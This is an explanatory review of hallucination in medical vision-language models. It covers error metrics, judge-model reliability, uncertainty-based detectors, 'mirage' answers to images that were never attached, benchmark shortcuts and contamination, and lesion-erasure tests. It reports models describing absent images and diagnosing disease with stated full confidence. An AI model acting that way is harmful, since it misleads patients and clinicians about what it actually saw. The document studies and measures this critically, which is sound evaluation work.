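Wang and Li recommend yes/no questions, where they suit the task, as the easiest way to reduce hallucination. The hallucination rate is 18 to 75 points lower with these questions than with open descriptions. But the answers cover only what was asked, so a doctor who asks only about an effusion won't learn of a broken rib.

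### Longer answers

Hallucinated outputs in HalluCXR averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for clean ones. Wang and Li suggest using length as a warning sign. They evaluate it by the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated output is longer than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC was 78.2% overall and reached 90.8% for InternVL2, compared with 50% for chance.

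Much of this could come from the mix of requests, because targeted questions get short answers and have low hallucination rates. Within each kind of request, the AUC was 78.9% for differential diagnoses, 64.5% for descriptions and 44.9% for targeted questions. Length therefore helps somewhat to predict hallucinations in open-ended answers, but not in answers to targeted questions. It is also a poor guide to which model hallucinates less. GPT-5.1 wrote the longest descriptions, averaging 2,084 characters, and hallucinated in 86.9% of them, while InternVL2 averaged 1,609 characters and hallucinated in 97.2%.

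Chain-of-thought reasoning can make a model look worse on a count of errors per response simply because the model writes more. Counting errors per statement corrects for length, but a model can then lower its rate by adding safe statements, such as that the ribs are visible. A fair comparison would report both figures or check the same list of findings with and without the reasoning.

### Omissions, denials and labels

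HalluCXR counted 44,888 separate errors, of which 50.3% were fabrications and 30.2% were omissions. Models with similar overall rates can have quite different mixes of errors. Gemini 3 Flash had 6,143 fabrications and 1,061 omissions, while LLaVA-NeXT had 2,845 fabrications and 2,864 omissions, so doctors would need to guard against different mistakes in the two models.

Fabrications and omissions also trade off against each other. Wang and Li combined the outputs of the six models and varied how many had to include a finding for it to be reported. When one was enough, the fabrication rate was 32.9% and the omission rate 12.4%. When three were required, fabrications fell to 5.4% but omissions rose to 53.0%. It is reasonable to call this a reduction in hallucination only if the omission rate is given too.

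Failing to mention an enlarged heart is different from saying "The heart is normal in size", which might stop a doctor from looking. Wang and Li's matcher counts both as omissions, and CHAIR counts neither. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition that counts the false statement as a hallucination but excludes the omission. The method splits a response into phrases and checks whether the image supports each one, including statements that something is normal or absent. It leaves out anything that can't be judged from the image. The invented reply has four phrases that can be checked, and two of them are false, the ones reporting consolidation and a normal heart.

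All these counts depend on the reference labels. In HalluCXR, a program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports and nobody rechecked the X-rays, so true remarks about unreported findings count as fabrications. Radiologists also hedge, and their reports list pneumonia as definite in 78 images and uncertain in 68. Wang and Li do not penalise a model for mentioning or omitting an uncertain finding. When they treated uncertain findings as absent, the rates rose by only 0.5 to 1.6 points. That check does not account for findings missing from the reports.

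Rates for individual findings are less reliable. Models missed 75.0% of fractures, but only 18 images had one. They missed 79.8% of cases labeled "enlarged cardiomediastinum", which refers to the heart and the tissues around it, but some models may have called this an enlarged heart, which has a separate label.

### Checking the judge

HalluCXR used a judge model to find errors that keyword matching cannot catch, such as a finding on the wrong side or a bad inference. The main judge, Gemini, received the labels, the radiologist's report and the model's output, and rated each error from 1 (no clinical impact) to 3 (wrong treatment or a missed finding). The severe-error rates are the share of outputs with at least one error rated 3.

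Two of the paper's co-authors, both trained in clinical informatics, annotated 250 outputs to check both methods. The keyword matcher agreed well with their annotations, with an F1 score of 0.959. The judge's F1 was 0.907 on the 210 outputs where both it and the annotators gave a verdict, but the underlying counts are much less reassuring than that score.

| | Judge: hallucinated | Judge: clean | Total |
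|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: hallucinated | 171 | 1 | 172 |
| Humans: clean | 34 | 4 | 38 |

F1 combines precision (171/205, or 83.4%) with recall (171/172, or 99.4%). In terms of the counts, it is

F1 = 2 × 171 / (2 × 171 + 34 + 1) = 0.907

A judge that flagged every output would have 172 true positives and 38 false positives, for an F1 of 344/382, or about 0.90. The real judge was barely better, flagging 34 of the 38 outputs that the humans called clean. F1 hardly reflects this because it ignores true negatives.

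Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them says "hallucinated". It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge and the humans agreed on 175 of 210 outputs, or 83.3%. The agreement expected by chance is

(205/210 × 172/210) + (5/210 × 38/210) = 80.4%

so kappa is (0.833 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.150.

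Kappa seems to be low because the judge wrongly flagged 34 of the 38 clean outputs as hallucinated. Wang and Li call the low value an artefact of the base rate, because nearly all the outputs were hallucinated. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one category dominates, but here it would have been even lower, about 0.10, if half the outputs had been hallucinated and the judge had flagged each type at the same rate as in the actual sample. With only 38 clean outputs, the estimate is rough, but the 95% interval for the share the judge correctly passed runs from about 4% to 24%.

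The severe-error rates, from 36.4% to 80.2%, come mostly from this judge. If it finds a hallucination in most clean outputs, some of the errors it rates as severe are probably not errors. For LLaVA-NeXT, the judge found severe errors in 74.7% of outputs, while the matcher found errors of any kind in only 67.1%. The gap is wider for BiomedCLIP on normal X-rays, where the judge found severe errors in 32.8% of outputs and the matcher found errors of any kind in 7.6%. BiomedCLIP only lists findings by their label names, so the matcher is very unlikely to have missed any it made up. Some of the gap may come from findings that are in the full reports but not in the labels, and false alarms by the judge are a likely cause of the rest.

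Wang and Li also found that the judge's severity ratings were within one point of the humans' in 97.1% of cases. But the scale runs from 1 to 3, so a judge that always answered 2 would be within one point every time. A second judge, GPT-5.1, agreed with Gemini on 97.4% of outputs about whether there was a hallucination, but two judges that flag nearly every output will almost always agree. The severe-error rates are therefore probably too high, though the published checks don't show by how much.

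Chang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate answers to medical knowledge questions from 0 (no hallucination) to 5, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with those of two human annotators. This supports using the model to rank answers, but it does not show that its ratings are neither too high nor too low overall, because a judge that added a point to every rating would have the same correlation.

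### Detectors that need no answer key

A hospital using one of these models has no reference answer for a new patient, so it would need some other sign that an answer may be false. The model's stated confidence does not help much. Qwen2-VL gave a confidence of 100% in 89% of its HalluCXR responses, and 73.6% of those responses contained a hallucination.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's own answers vary in meaning. The detector samples several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the output, and groups them by meaning. If *P*(*c*) is the probability of group *c*, the entropy is −Σ *P*(*c*) log *P*(*c*). It is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

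A model that ignores the image can still give the same answer every time, for example because most collapsed lung tissue in its training data was in the right lower lobe. VASE, which Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering*, tries to correct for this. It collects ten answers, each to a slightly cropped, rotated or brightened copy of the image. It then repeats the process with a noisy image and combines the two sets of probabilities, *P* and *P*′:

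*P*con = softmax((1 + α)*P* − α*P*′)

The softmax turns the results back into probabilities. α controls how strongly the noisy image counts, and Liao and colleagues set it to 1. An answer that is just as probable with the noisy image loses weight, since it probably came from the question. The VASE score is the entropy of *P*con.

*V-Loop* (Jin, Liao and Xia, 2026) describes a detector that turns a model's answer into a new question. If the answer is that a pneumothorax is in the left upper lung, the new question is what abnormality is in the left upper lung. The detector also makes the model reuse its earlier pattern of attention to the image. If the second answer is not "pneumothorax", the detector flags the first. Some questions, such as what type of scan this is, can't be reversed, so the detector rewords them and compares the answers.

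Both methods can miss a mistake that the model makes consistently. For example, the model may report a non-existent pneumothorax ten times, and report it again in response to V-Loop's question about what is there. V-Loop can also raise a false alarm if the same part of the lung has a second abnormality and the model names that one.

The usual score for these detectors is again the AUC, here the probability that a hallucinated answer gets a higher warning score than a correct one. With the model CheXagent on open questions about chest X-rays, VASE reached 87.8% and ordinary semantic entropy reached 86.5%. On open questions from VQA-RAD, the figures were 76.5% and 73.0%. V-Loop scored between 60.0% and 72.9% on the open questions of three datasets with three other models. With one of those models, Lingshu-7B, it scored 50.0% on the full VQA-RAD test set, no better than chance. Combining the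 two methods worked better than either alone on VQA-Med-2019, another radiology dataset, with AUCs of 73.5% to 78.1% on open questions.

These figures measure how well a detector ranks answers, not how often a model hallucinates. A detector could have an AUC of 80% both on a model that is wrong 10% of the time and on one that is wrong 90% of the time. To flag individual answers, a hospital would have to choose a cut-off, which would determine the share of answers flagged.

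The AUCs also depend on labels from another model. Both Liao and colleagues and Jin and colleagues used GREEN, which compares an answer with the reference and divides the number of matched findings by the number of matched findings plus errors. Jin and colleagues count any score below 1 as a hallucination, so an answer with nine correct findings and one error gets the same label as one that is entirely false.

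Zou and colleagues built a detector for their phrase-level definition. It finds the part of the image that a phrase seems to refer to, blurs it and asks the model again. With the model MedGemma on chest X-ray reports, its AUC was 79.8%, compared with 76.6% for VASE. Although Zou and colleagues emphasize what the image supports, most of their labels came from two language models that compared the responses with reference answers. They kept only the labels on which both models agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. They also made a cleaner test of 200 phrases by taking true statements and changing one detail, such as left to right. Two clinicians reviewed every phrase against its image. The detector's AUC on this test was 80.1% for reports and 82.1% for answers to questions.

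## Removing the image: how much of a benchmark score needs no picture

If the image is removed, a model that depends on it should either point out that nothing is attached or do no better than guessing. In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues at Stanford tested this on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and several related models. The models described an image anyway more than half the time, and their answers were far more accurate than guessing.

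### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues call it a mirage when a model describes visual details with no image present and shows no sign of uncertainty. They distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to its description of a real image. Under the broader definition used so far, a mirage is also a hallucination, even when the final answer is correct, because no image supports the description.

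The Phantom-0 test has 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, some of them medical. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The models received each question without an image. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither, and it averaged above 60% across the categories for the models tested.

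The rate rose to 90–100% for most models when the prompt included a typical benchmark instruction, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Mirages were less common in the companies' chat apps than when the team sent questions directly to the models, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" brought them back.

The judging rule is loose enough that a model would count as having a mirage if it declined to read X-rays on safety grounds without mentioning the missing image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compared two other judges with human labels and found that both overestimated the overall mirage rate, so the 60% figure may be somewhat high.

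The models described missing medical images in detail. Asked to identify the tissue on a non-existent slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The team also told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked it for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five image types. Diagnoses of disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, outnumbered normal results and non-answers combined. If a patient's photograph of a mole failed to upload, a model could still tell them to seek urgent treatment.

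Models may also answer without using the image when it is provided. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels a response as a mirage if its wording is nearly the same as the model's response without the image. Simple classifiers could predict this label from the model's internal activations, with up to 85% accuracy for one model and 81% for another. The label is rough, since a model that guesses correctly without the image may give the same answer after examining the image.

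### The mirage score and the coin toss

To find out how much these blind answers are worth on benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues define a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image

Four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were removed. Three of the benchmarks were medical: VQA-RAD, MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level clinical questions). The share of accuracy kept on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

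The models ran in extended thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Asadi and colleagues report that this mode raised accuracy both with and without images, though they give no figures. Some of the gain must therefore come from better use of the text, so a higher score after reasoning does not by itself show that the model used the image better.

The mirage score is easy to misread because it does not correct for chance. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions, half with the answer yes, and a model gets 75 right with the images. Without them, it guesses at random and gets about 50 right. Its mirage score is 50/75, or 0.67, even though it used no information from the text. A weaker model that gets 60 right with the images would score 0.83 with the same random guesses.

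Subtracting the accuracy expected by chance, *c*, from both figures fixes this:

corrected score = (accuracy without the image − *c*) / (accuracy with the image − *c*)

The coin-tosser now scores (50 − 50)/(75 − 50) = 0. If the model instead got 60 right without the images, its uncorrected score would be 0.80 and its corrected score 0.40, meaning that the text alone would provide 40% of the model's advantage over guessing.

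Asadi and colleagues published enough counts to make this correction for three models on two benchmarks. Both benchmarks use five answer options, so *c* is taken as 20%.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
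| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

The correction lowers every score, but even without the image, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro keep more than half of their advantage over guessing.

Asadi and colleagues state that for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them, which means every mirage score was above 50%. But the counts for Gemini 3 Pro give scores of 47% and 49%. Those counts come from a later part of the paper, so they may be from a different run.

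The claim is weaker than it sounds for VQA-RAD. The version they used has 430 yes/no questions. On a balanced yes/no test, random guessing gives a mirage score of at least 50%, because accuracy with images can't exceed 100%.

The corrected score becomes unstable when accuracy with images is close to chance, and it turns negative if the model refuses to answer without images. If one answer is more common than the others, *c* should be the accuracy of always giving that answer.

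### A text-only model at the top of ReXVQA

Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test questions.

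*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 X-ray studies. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the radiologists' reports, without the X-rays. The team describes checks for clinical accuracy, difficulty, duplicates and agreement with the X-ray, but does not describe trying to answer the questions from the text alone. GPT-4o also wrote three wrong options for each question, and any patterns in how it wrote them would recur hundreds of thousands of times.

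The radiologists in the comparison were three residents, doctors still in specialist training, who scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3% on questions about 200 cases. They had not studied 100,000 ReXVQA questions beforehand, and the frontier models had not been fine-tuned on them either. The result shows that the text of ReXVQA contains enough clues to earn a top score, but not whether the frontier models used those clues or how much of their scores came from them.

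The small model also wrote explanations for its answers. Asadi and colleagues judged them comparable to the reference explanations, and in some cases indistinguishable from them. A model can therefore learn to write a fluent account of what an X-ray shows without ever receiving one.

### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with omitting the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 did worse in most question categories when asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark, its accuracy was lower in 23 categories, higher in five and the same in two.

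The researchers suggest that the model works in two different ways. When it behaves as though an image exists, it may draw on associations that it does not use when guessing deliberately. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the scores, and nobody has identified the mechanism. The guessing prompt also asked the model to write down its reason, so the two conditions differed in more than one respect. Whatever the explanation, a benchmark filtered by asking models to guess can still contain many questions that they can answer without the image.

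### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter, B-Clean, for comparing a chosen set of models on an existing benchmark. It works as follows:

1. Give each model every question without the image, and without mentioning that the image is missing. Record which questions it gets right.
2. Remove every question that at least one of the models got right.
3. As an optional extra, train a text-only model on the removed questions and on the benchmark's training set, if it has one. Remove any further questions that this model gets right.
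4. Test all the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images.

They applied it to three benchmarks with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, skipping the optional step. It removed 77.0% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74.3% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% in MMMU-Pro. On the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4% for GPT-5.1, from 68.8% to 23.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 63.5% to 22.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

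Lucky guesses account for much of the removal. On a five-option benchmark whose text gives no help, each model would still guess 20% of the answers correctly, so three models guessing independently would remove 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions. On a yes/no benchmark, they would remove 87.5%. The removal therefore doesn't show that three quarters of MicroVQA can be answered without a microscope image.

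The filter also partly explains the low accuracies. It keeps only questions whose text led all three models to a wrong answer, so a model that sensibly combines the text with the image will do unusually badly on them. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures, or comparing them with the scores of a model that wasn't used in the filtering.

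### Cases from medical journals

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by a Microsoft team unrelated to the MedVH group, removed the images from diagnostic questions based on the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Each question combines a short description of the patient with one or more images. The last two columns cover 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image.

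| Model | NEJM, with | NEJM, without | JAMA, with | JAMA, without | 175 questions, with | 175 questions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

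The small drops on JAMA may reflect legitimate reasoning from the text, since a good doctor could often name the disease from a patient's age, symptoms and test results. Three clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged JAMA mostly solvable from its text. The 175 questions are more troubling because many ask little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Random guessing would score 20% on them, yet four of the five models scored between 33% and 38%.

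GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it refused to answer, which is the desired behaviour when the image is missing. A benchmark that marks refusals as wrong gives them less credit than confident guesses.

Gu and colleagues looked for the source of the extra accuracy by replacing the wrong options, one at a time, with answers from unrelated questions. With the image, this made the questions easier, as expected, and GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9% when all four had been replaced. Without the image, its accuracy fell steadily from 37.7% to 20.0%, the level of chance, so the original wrong options had been helping it. Perhaps the model recognised questions from its training by their sets of options, or perhaps the correct answer tends to resemble the wrong options that question writers choose. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

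Shuffling the options also lowered GPT-5's accuracy without the image from 37.7% to 32.0%, a drop of ten questions out of 175. The same shuffle raised its accuracy with the image by eight questions, so the drop may be noise.

For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% with the original images to 51.7% with the new ones, though they note that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

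They also tried chain-of-thought prompting on about 100 questions from NEJM and VQA-RAD. It lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. In the models' explanations, they found correct answers justified by features that weren't in the image, and early misreadings that later steps reinforced.

### What a model answers when it has nothing to go on

A large drop in accuracy without the image may not show that a model relies on it. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaced the images in Italian clinical questions with blanks. Lotfinia and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 27.9% for GPT-4o but only 2.4% to 8.5% for three other models, and argue that such figures depend heavily on a model's default response.

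In one test, chest X-rays were replaced with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B all make some use of real X-rays, but when given noise or the cat, they either answered no to questions about findings or didn't answer. Their accuracy on the questions they answered was therefore the share whose correct answer was no. A model that behaves this way would seem to need the image very little on a test where that share is 75%, but to depend on it heavily on a test where the share is 25%.

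A text-only model can benefit from the mix of answers in the same way. MedGemma-27B-text, which received no X-rays, scored 55.3% on the full set of 2,548 questions, higher than two VLMs that did receive them, LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%). But always answering no would have scored 52.0%. The text-only model answered yes to 92.6% of the questions about findings, which explains the high score mentioned earlier on the part of the test where every finding was present.

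Lotfinia and colleagues therefore prefer to replace the X-ray with another patient's. In one condition, the new X-ray has the same label for the finding, and in the other it has the opposite label. They count how many of the model's originally correct answers change. A model that reads the finding from the image should change its answer only when the label changes.

The three VLMs named above changed 48% to 54% of their correct answers when the label was reversed, and 22% to 26% when it stayed the same. So they were using the X-rays, but they kept about half of their correct answers even when the X-ray contradicted them. LLaVA-Med-7B changed none in either condition. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% when the label was reversed and 13.6% when it stayed the same, so its answers hardly depended on the label. Every question gets an X-ray of each kind, so a model gains nothing on this test by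 always answering yes or always answering no.

Swapping in another patient's X-ray doesn't show which part of the image affects the model's answer, because the two X-rays may also differ in tubes, angle or other diseases. Identifying that part requires altering only the region with the disease. Work on reinforcement learning also uses shuffled images, to measure how much training changes a model's reliance on the image.

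### Where the clues come from

The simplest clue to an answer without the image is how often each answer occurs. *Cause-Effect Driven Optimization for Robust Medical Visual Question Answering with Language Biases* (2025) rearranged SLAKE and VQA-RAD to expose models that depend on this clue. The method groups questions by their opening words. Within each group, it puts 39 of every 40 examples with the most common answer in the training set, and 39 of every 40 with the second most common answer in the test set. If a group had 800 questions with the answer yes and 400 with the answer no, the training set would get 780 yes questions and 10 no questions, and the test set would get 20 yes questions and 390 no questions. A model that had learned to always answer yes would score about 5% on that group's test questions.

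A question's wording can also reveal what is in the image. VQA-RAD's question "Is the mass on the left or right?" reveals that there is a mass, and PathVQA's question about "thrombosed vessels" names a finding. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2025) gave several VLMs only the text of the questions and recorded accuracies of 11.5% to 33% on VQA-RAD and SLAKE, and 2% to 10% on the open-ended questions of its own CT and MRI benchmark. These tests are a useful check on the mirage scores because guessing rarely produces the right answer when there are no options to choose from.

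Another weakness of multiple-choice questions is that a model may be able to rule out the wrong options without the image. For example, a question about a knee scan that offers one knee injury and three brain diseases can be answered without the scan. For disease questions, Butsanets and colleagues took all the wrong options from diseases of the same part of the body, and always included "no pathology seen" as an option. Without images, the models' accuracy on these questions fell to about 25%, which is chance for four options. Their accuracy stayed noticeably above chance on the medical part of MMMU, an older academic benchmark.

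Questions written by language models have their own patterns. *MedLVR* (2026) describes this problem in its training data, for which a language model wrote questions from a diagnosis and some clinical context. The model had no image, so it mostly asked about features typical of the disease, such as lesion shape, and some questions could be answered from medical knowledge alone. PMC-VQA can have the same problem because its text-only filter catches only the clues that the filtering model learned to use.

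*Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) reports that most test images in VQA-RAD's official split also appear in the training set. Some test questions are also paraphrases of training questions with the same answer. Google's researchers made new splits that share no images, and Asadi and colleagues used Google's split for their VQA-RAD results. This overlap matters most for models fine-tuned on VQA-RAD.

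A model's original training data, taken from the internet, may also have included the test data. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, looked for signs of this in four open VLMs. A public dataset file normally lists its questions in a fixed order, so a model trained on that file may assign a higher probability to the questions in that order than in a random one. In one test, the team compared the original order with 10,000 random ones.

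Qwen2.5-VL showed a significant effect of SLAKE's original question order (*p* = 0.0005), while two older models with no medical training did not. LLaVA-OneVision showed the effect on PathVQA, suggesting it had seen the benchmark before, but so did one of the older models. Xu and colleagues attributed the older model's result to PathVQA grouping its questions by slide. On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, another large benchmark, all five models under test showed the effect, but the older model used for comparison did not.

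Xu and colleagues also compared the images with 1.85 million figures from medical papers. For SLAKE, 19.8% of the test images had a very close match by one method and 4.2% by a stricter one. The team inspected all 20 images flagged by the stricter method and found little sign of leakage. With at most one doubtful exception, the matches were X-rays or scans of the same kind and from the same angle, but of different patients. Two further detectors, which rely on how predictable each answer is to a model, flagged the older model as readily as the others, so the team advises against using these detectors alone.

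VQA-RAD passed both the order test and the image comparison, and the researchers who ran these tests recommend it as the safer choice among the three main datasets they examined. They did not test PMC-VQA. Their recommendation concerns leakage into the original training of four fairly small open models, so it does not rule out leakage in frontier models, where at least one result is suspicious. When Asadi and colleagues added the benchmark's name to the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The name contains no medical information, so the model had presumably learned something about the benchmarks themselves.

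## Erasing the lesion: whether the answer follows the evidence

To find out whether a model that reports a polyp relied on the polyp, the bowel around it or an instrument in the frame, researchers have to remove the polyp and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Whole-image tests, including those with blank, shuffled and mismatched images in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), cannot show which of these the model used.

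Lotfinia and colleagues came close to this by blacking out the part of an X-ray that a radiologist had marked, or an equal area elsewhere. But a black patch hides the tissue without showing that it is healthy, so "no" is not clearly the right answer. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, filled the area with artificial tissue instead and tested nine commercial models from the autumn of 2026.

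### Erasures and control edits

Their main test has 507 cases from public collections of colonoscopy frames, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. In 219 of them, an expert has outlined a lesion. Each of these cases has three versions:

- The original image.
- An erased image, in which a program called LaMa fills the outlined area and a 5-pixel margin with texture that matches the surroundings.
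- A control-edited image, in which LaMa fills an area of the same shape elsewhere and leaves the lesion untouched.

The other 288 cases are unedited images without a lesion. A model gets the same yes/no question, such as "Is there a polyp in this image?", about all three versions of a case, and the same kind of question about the lesion-free images. There are also 170 degraded copies, for which the right response is to ask for a better image.

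The team included the control edit because this kind of filling leaves traces. A classifier they trained to tell control-edited images from untouched ones did so with an AUC of 0.826. A model might therefore answer "absent" because an image looks edited, whether or not the lesion is gone.

Gurram and colleagues left out lesions that cover more than 20% of the image, as well as 623 diffuse findings on chest X-rays. The results therefore apply to compact lesions that a mask can enclose.

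### The evidence sensitivity gap

A model denies a lesion if it answers that the finding is absent or declines to decide. The evidence sensitivity gap (ESG) is

ESG = share of erased images denied − share of control-edited images denied

MedScope-4B, which the team trained on such edits, reported the lesion absent in 90.4% of the erased images and 14.6% of the control-edited ones. Its ESG is 0.904 − 0.146 = 0.758. The table compares this score with those of some simple strategies.

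| Strategy or model | Erased images denied | Control-edited images denied | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports the finding | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always answers "absent" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Answers "absent" to any edited image | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Follows the lesion perfectly | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| MedScope-4B | 90.4% | 14.6% | 0.758 |

A model that always gives the same answer scores zero because its answer doesn't change between the two edits. A model that only detects whether an image was edited also scores zero, because both images contain an edit of the same shape made with the same tool.

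The share of erased lesions that a model still reports is easier to understand than the ESG, but a model can lower it by reporting very little, as with CHAIR. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older open model, reported 5.5% of the erased lesions, but it was right on only 14.4% of the images that showed a lesion. Its ESG was 0.146.

### Nine commercial models

In the table below, the lesion images are the originals and the control-edited images together.

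| Model | Lesion images correct | Finding reported on erased images | Finding reported on lesion-free images | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 51.6% | 26.7% | 0.384 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 0.342 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
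| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8% | 58.9% | 30.9% | 0.324 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |

All nine models had similar accuracy on images that show a lesion, between 82.9% and 88.8%. But they still reported the finding on 41.1% to 61.6% of the images from which LaMa had erased it. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most accurate on lesion images and also reported findings most often on lesion-free ones, a pattern that a bias towards answering yes would produce. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, had an ESG of 0.338, in the middle of the range for the commercial models.

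Some of these answers may be correct. About half of the questions ask only whether there is an abnormality, and an erased image may still contain another one. When the question named the finding, the models reported it on 37.7% to 53.5% of erased images, compared with 44.8% to 70.5% for the general questions. Some labels of the lesion-free images may also be wrong, since at least seven of the nine models reported a finding on 26 of the 288.

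Gurram and colleagues also asked three of the models, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to describe any abnormal findings in 36 of the cases in free text. The three still reported the erased finding in 38.9% to 52.8% of the images, so the yes/no format doesn't explain the result.

The editing tool does matter for at least one model. On 125 cases, Gemini 4 Argon reported 32.8% of the lesions erased with LaMa but only 8.8% of those erased with an older tool, TELEA. Its ESG barely changed, rising from 0.536 to 0.560. Together, the reporting rates and ESG imply that the model denied about 35% of intact lesions after a TELEA control edit, up from about 14% with LaMa. Most of the apparent improvement arose because the model was more likely to deny lesions in any image edited with TELEA. This effect could not have been detected without the control edit.

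### What specialists saw in the erased images

An erased image is a fair test only if no visible sign of the finding remains. Filling in a brain tumour leaves the neighbouring tissue pushed aside, and a breast mass can cast a shadow on ultrasound that extends beyond its outline. A model that reports a finding from such signs is using evidence still in the image.

Gurram and colleagues therefore asked a radiologist and a gastroenterologist to read 212 of the images, including 36 LaMa erasures, without knowing which ones the team had edited. The team had decided in advance to accept the erasures only if the upper 95% limit for the share still showing the finding was at most 10%. With 36 images, the erasures could pass only if the specialists saw the finding in none of them, but they saw it in 16.

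This is a serious weakness, though the 16 may not all be failed erasures, because the specialists also reported a finding on 5 of 36 unedited, lesion-free images.

| Images, by the specialist's reading | Number | Finding reported by the nine models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Erased, finding still present | 16 | 64.6% |
| Erased, finding not reported | 20 | 43.3% (95% interval 31.7% to 56.1%) |
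| Unedited and lesion-free, confirmed | 31 | 15.8% (9.3% to 22.2%) |

The models reported the finding more often on images where the specialist also reported it, so remnants of lesions account for part of the main result. But the models still reported the finding on the 20 accepted erasures at nearly three times the rate for confirmed lesion-free images. MedScope-4B reported it on one of the 20, and the other models each reported it on between 5 and 12. The comparison is rough because the lesion-free images come from other cases and don't always show the same parts of the body.

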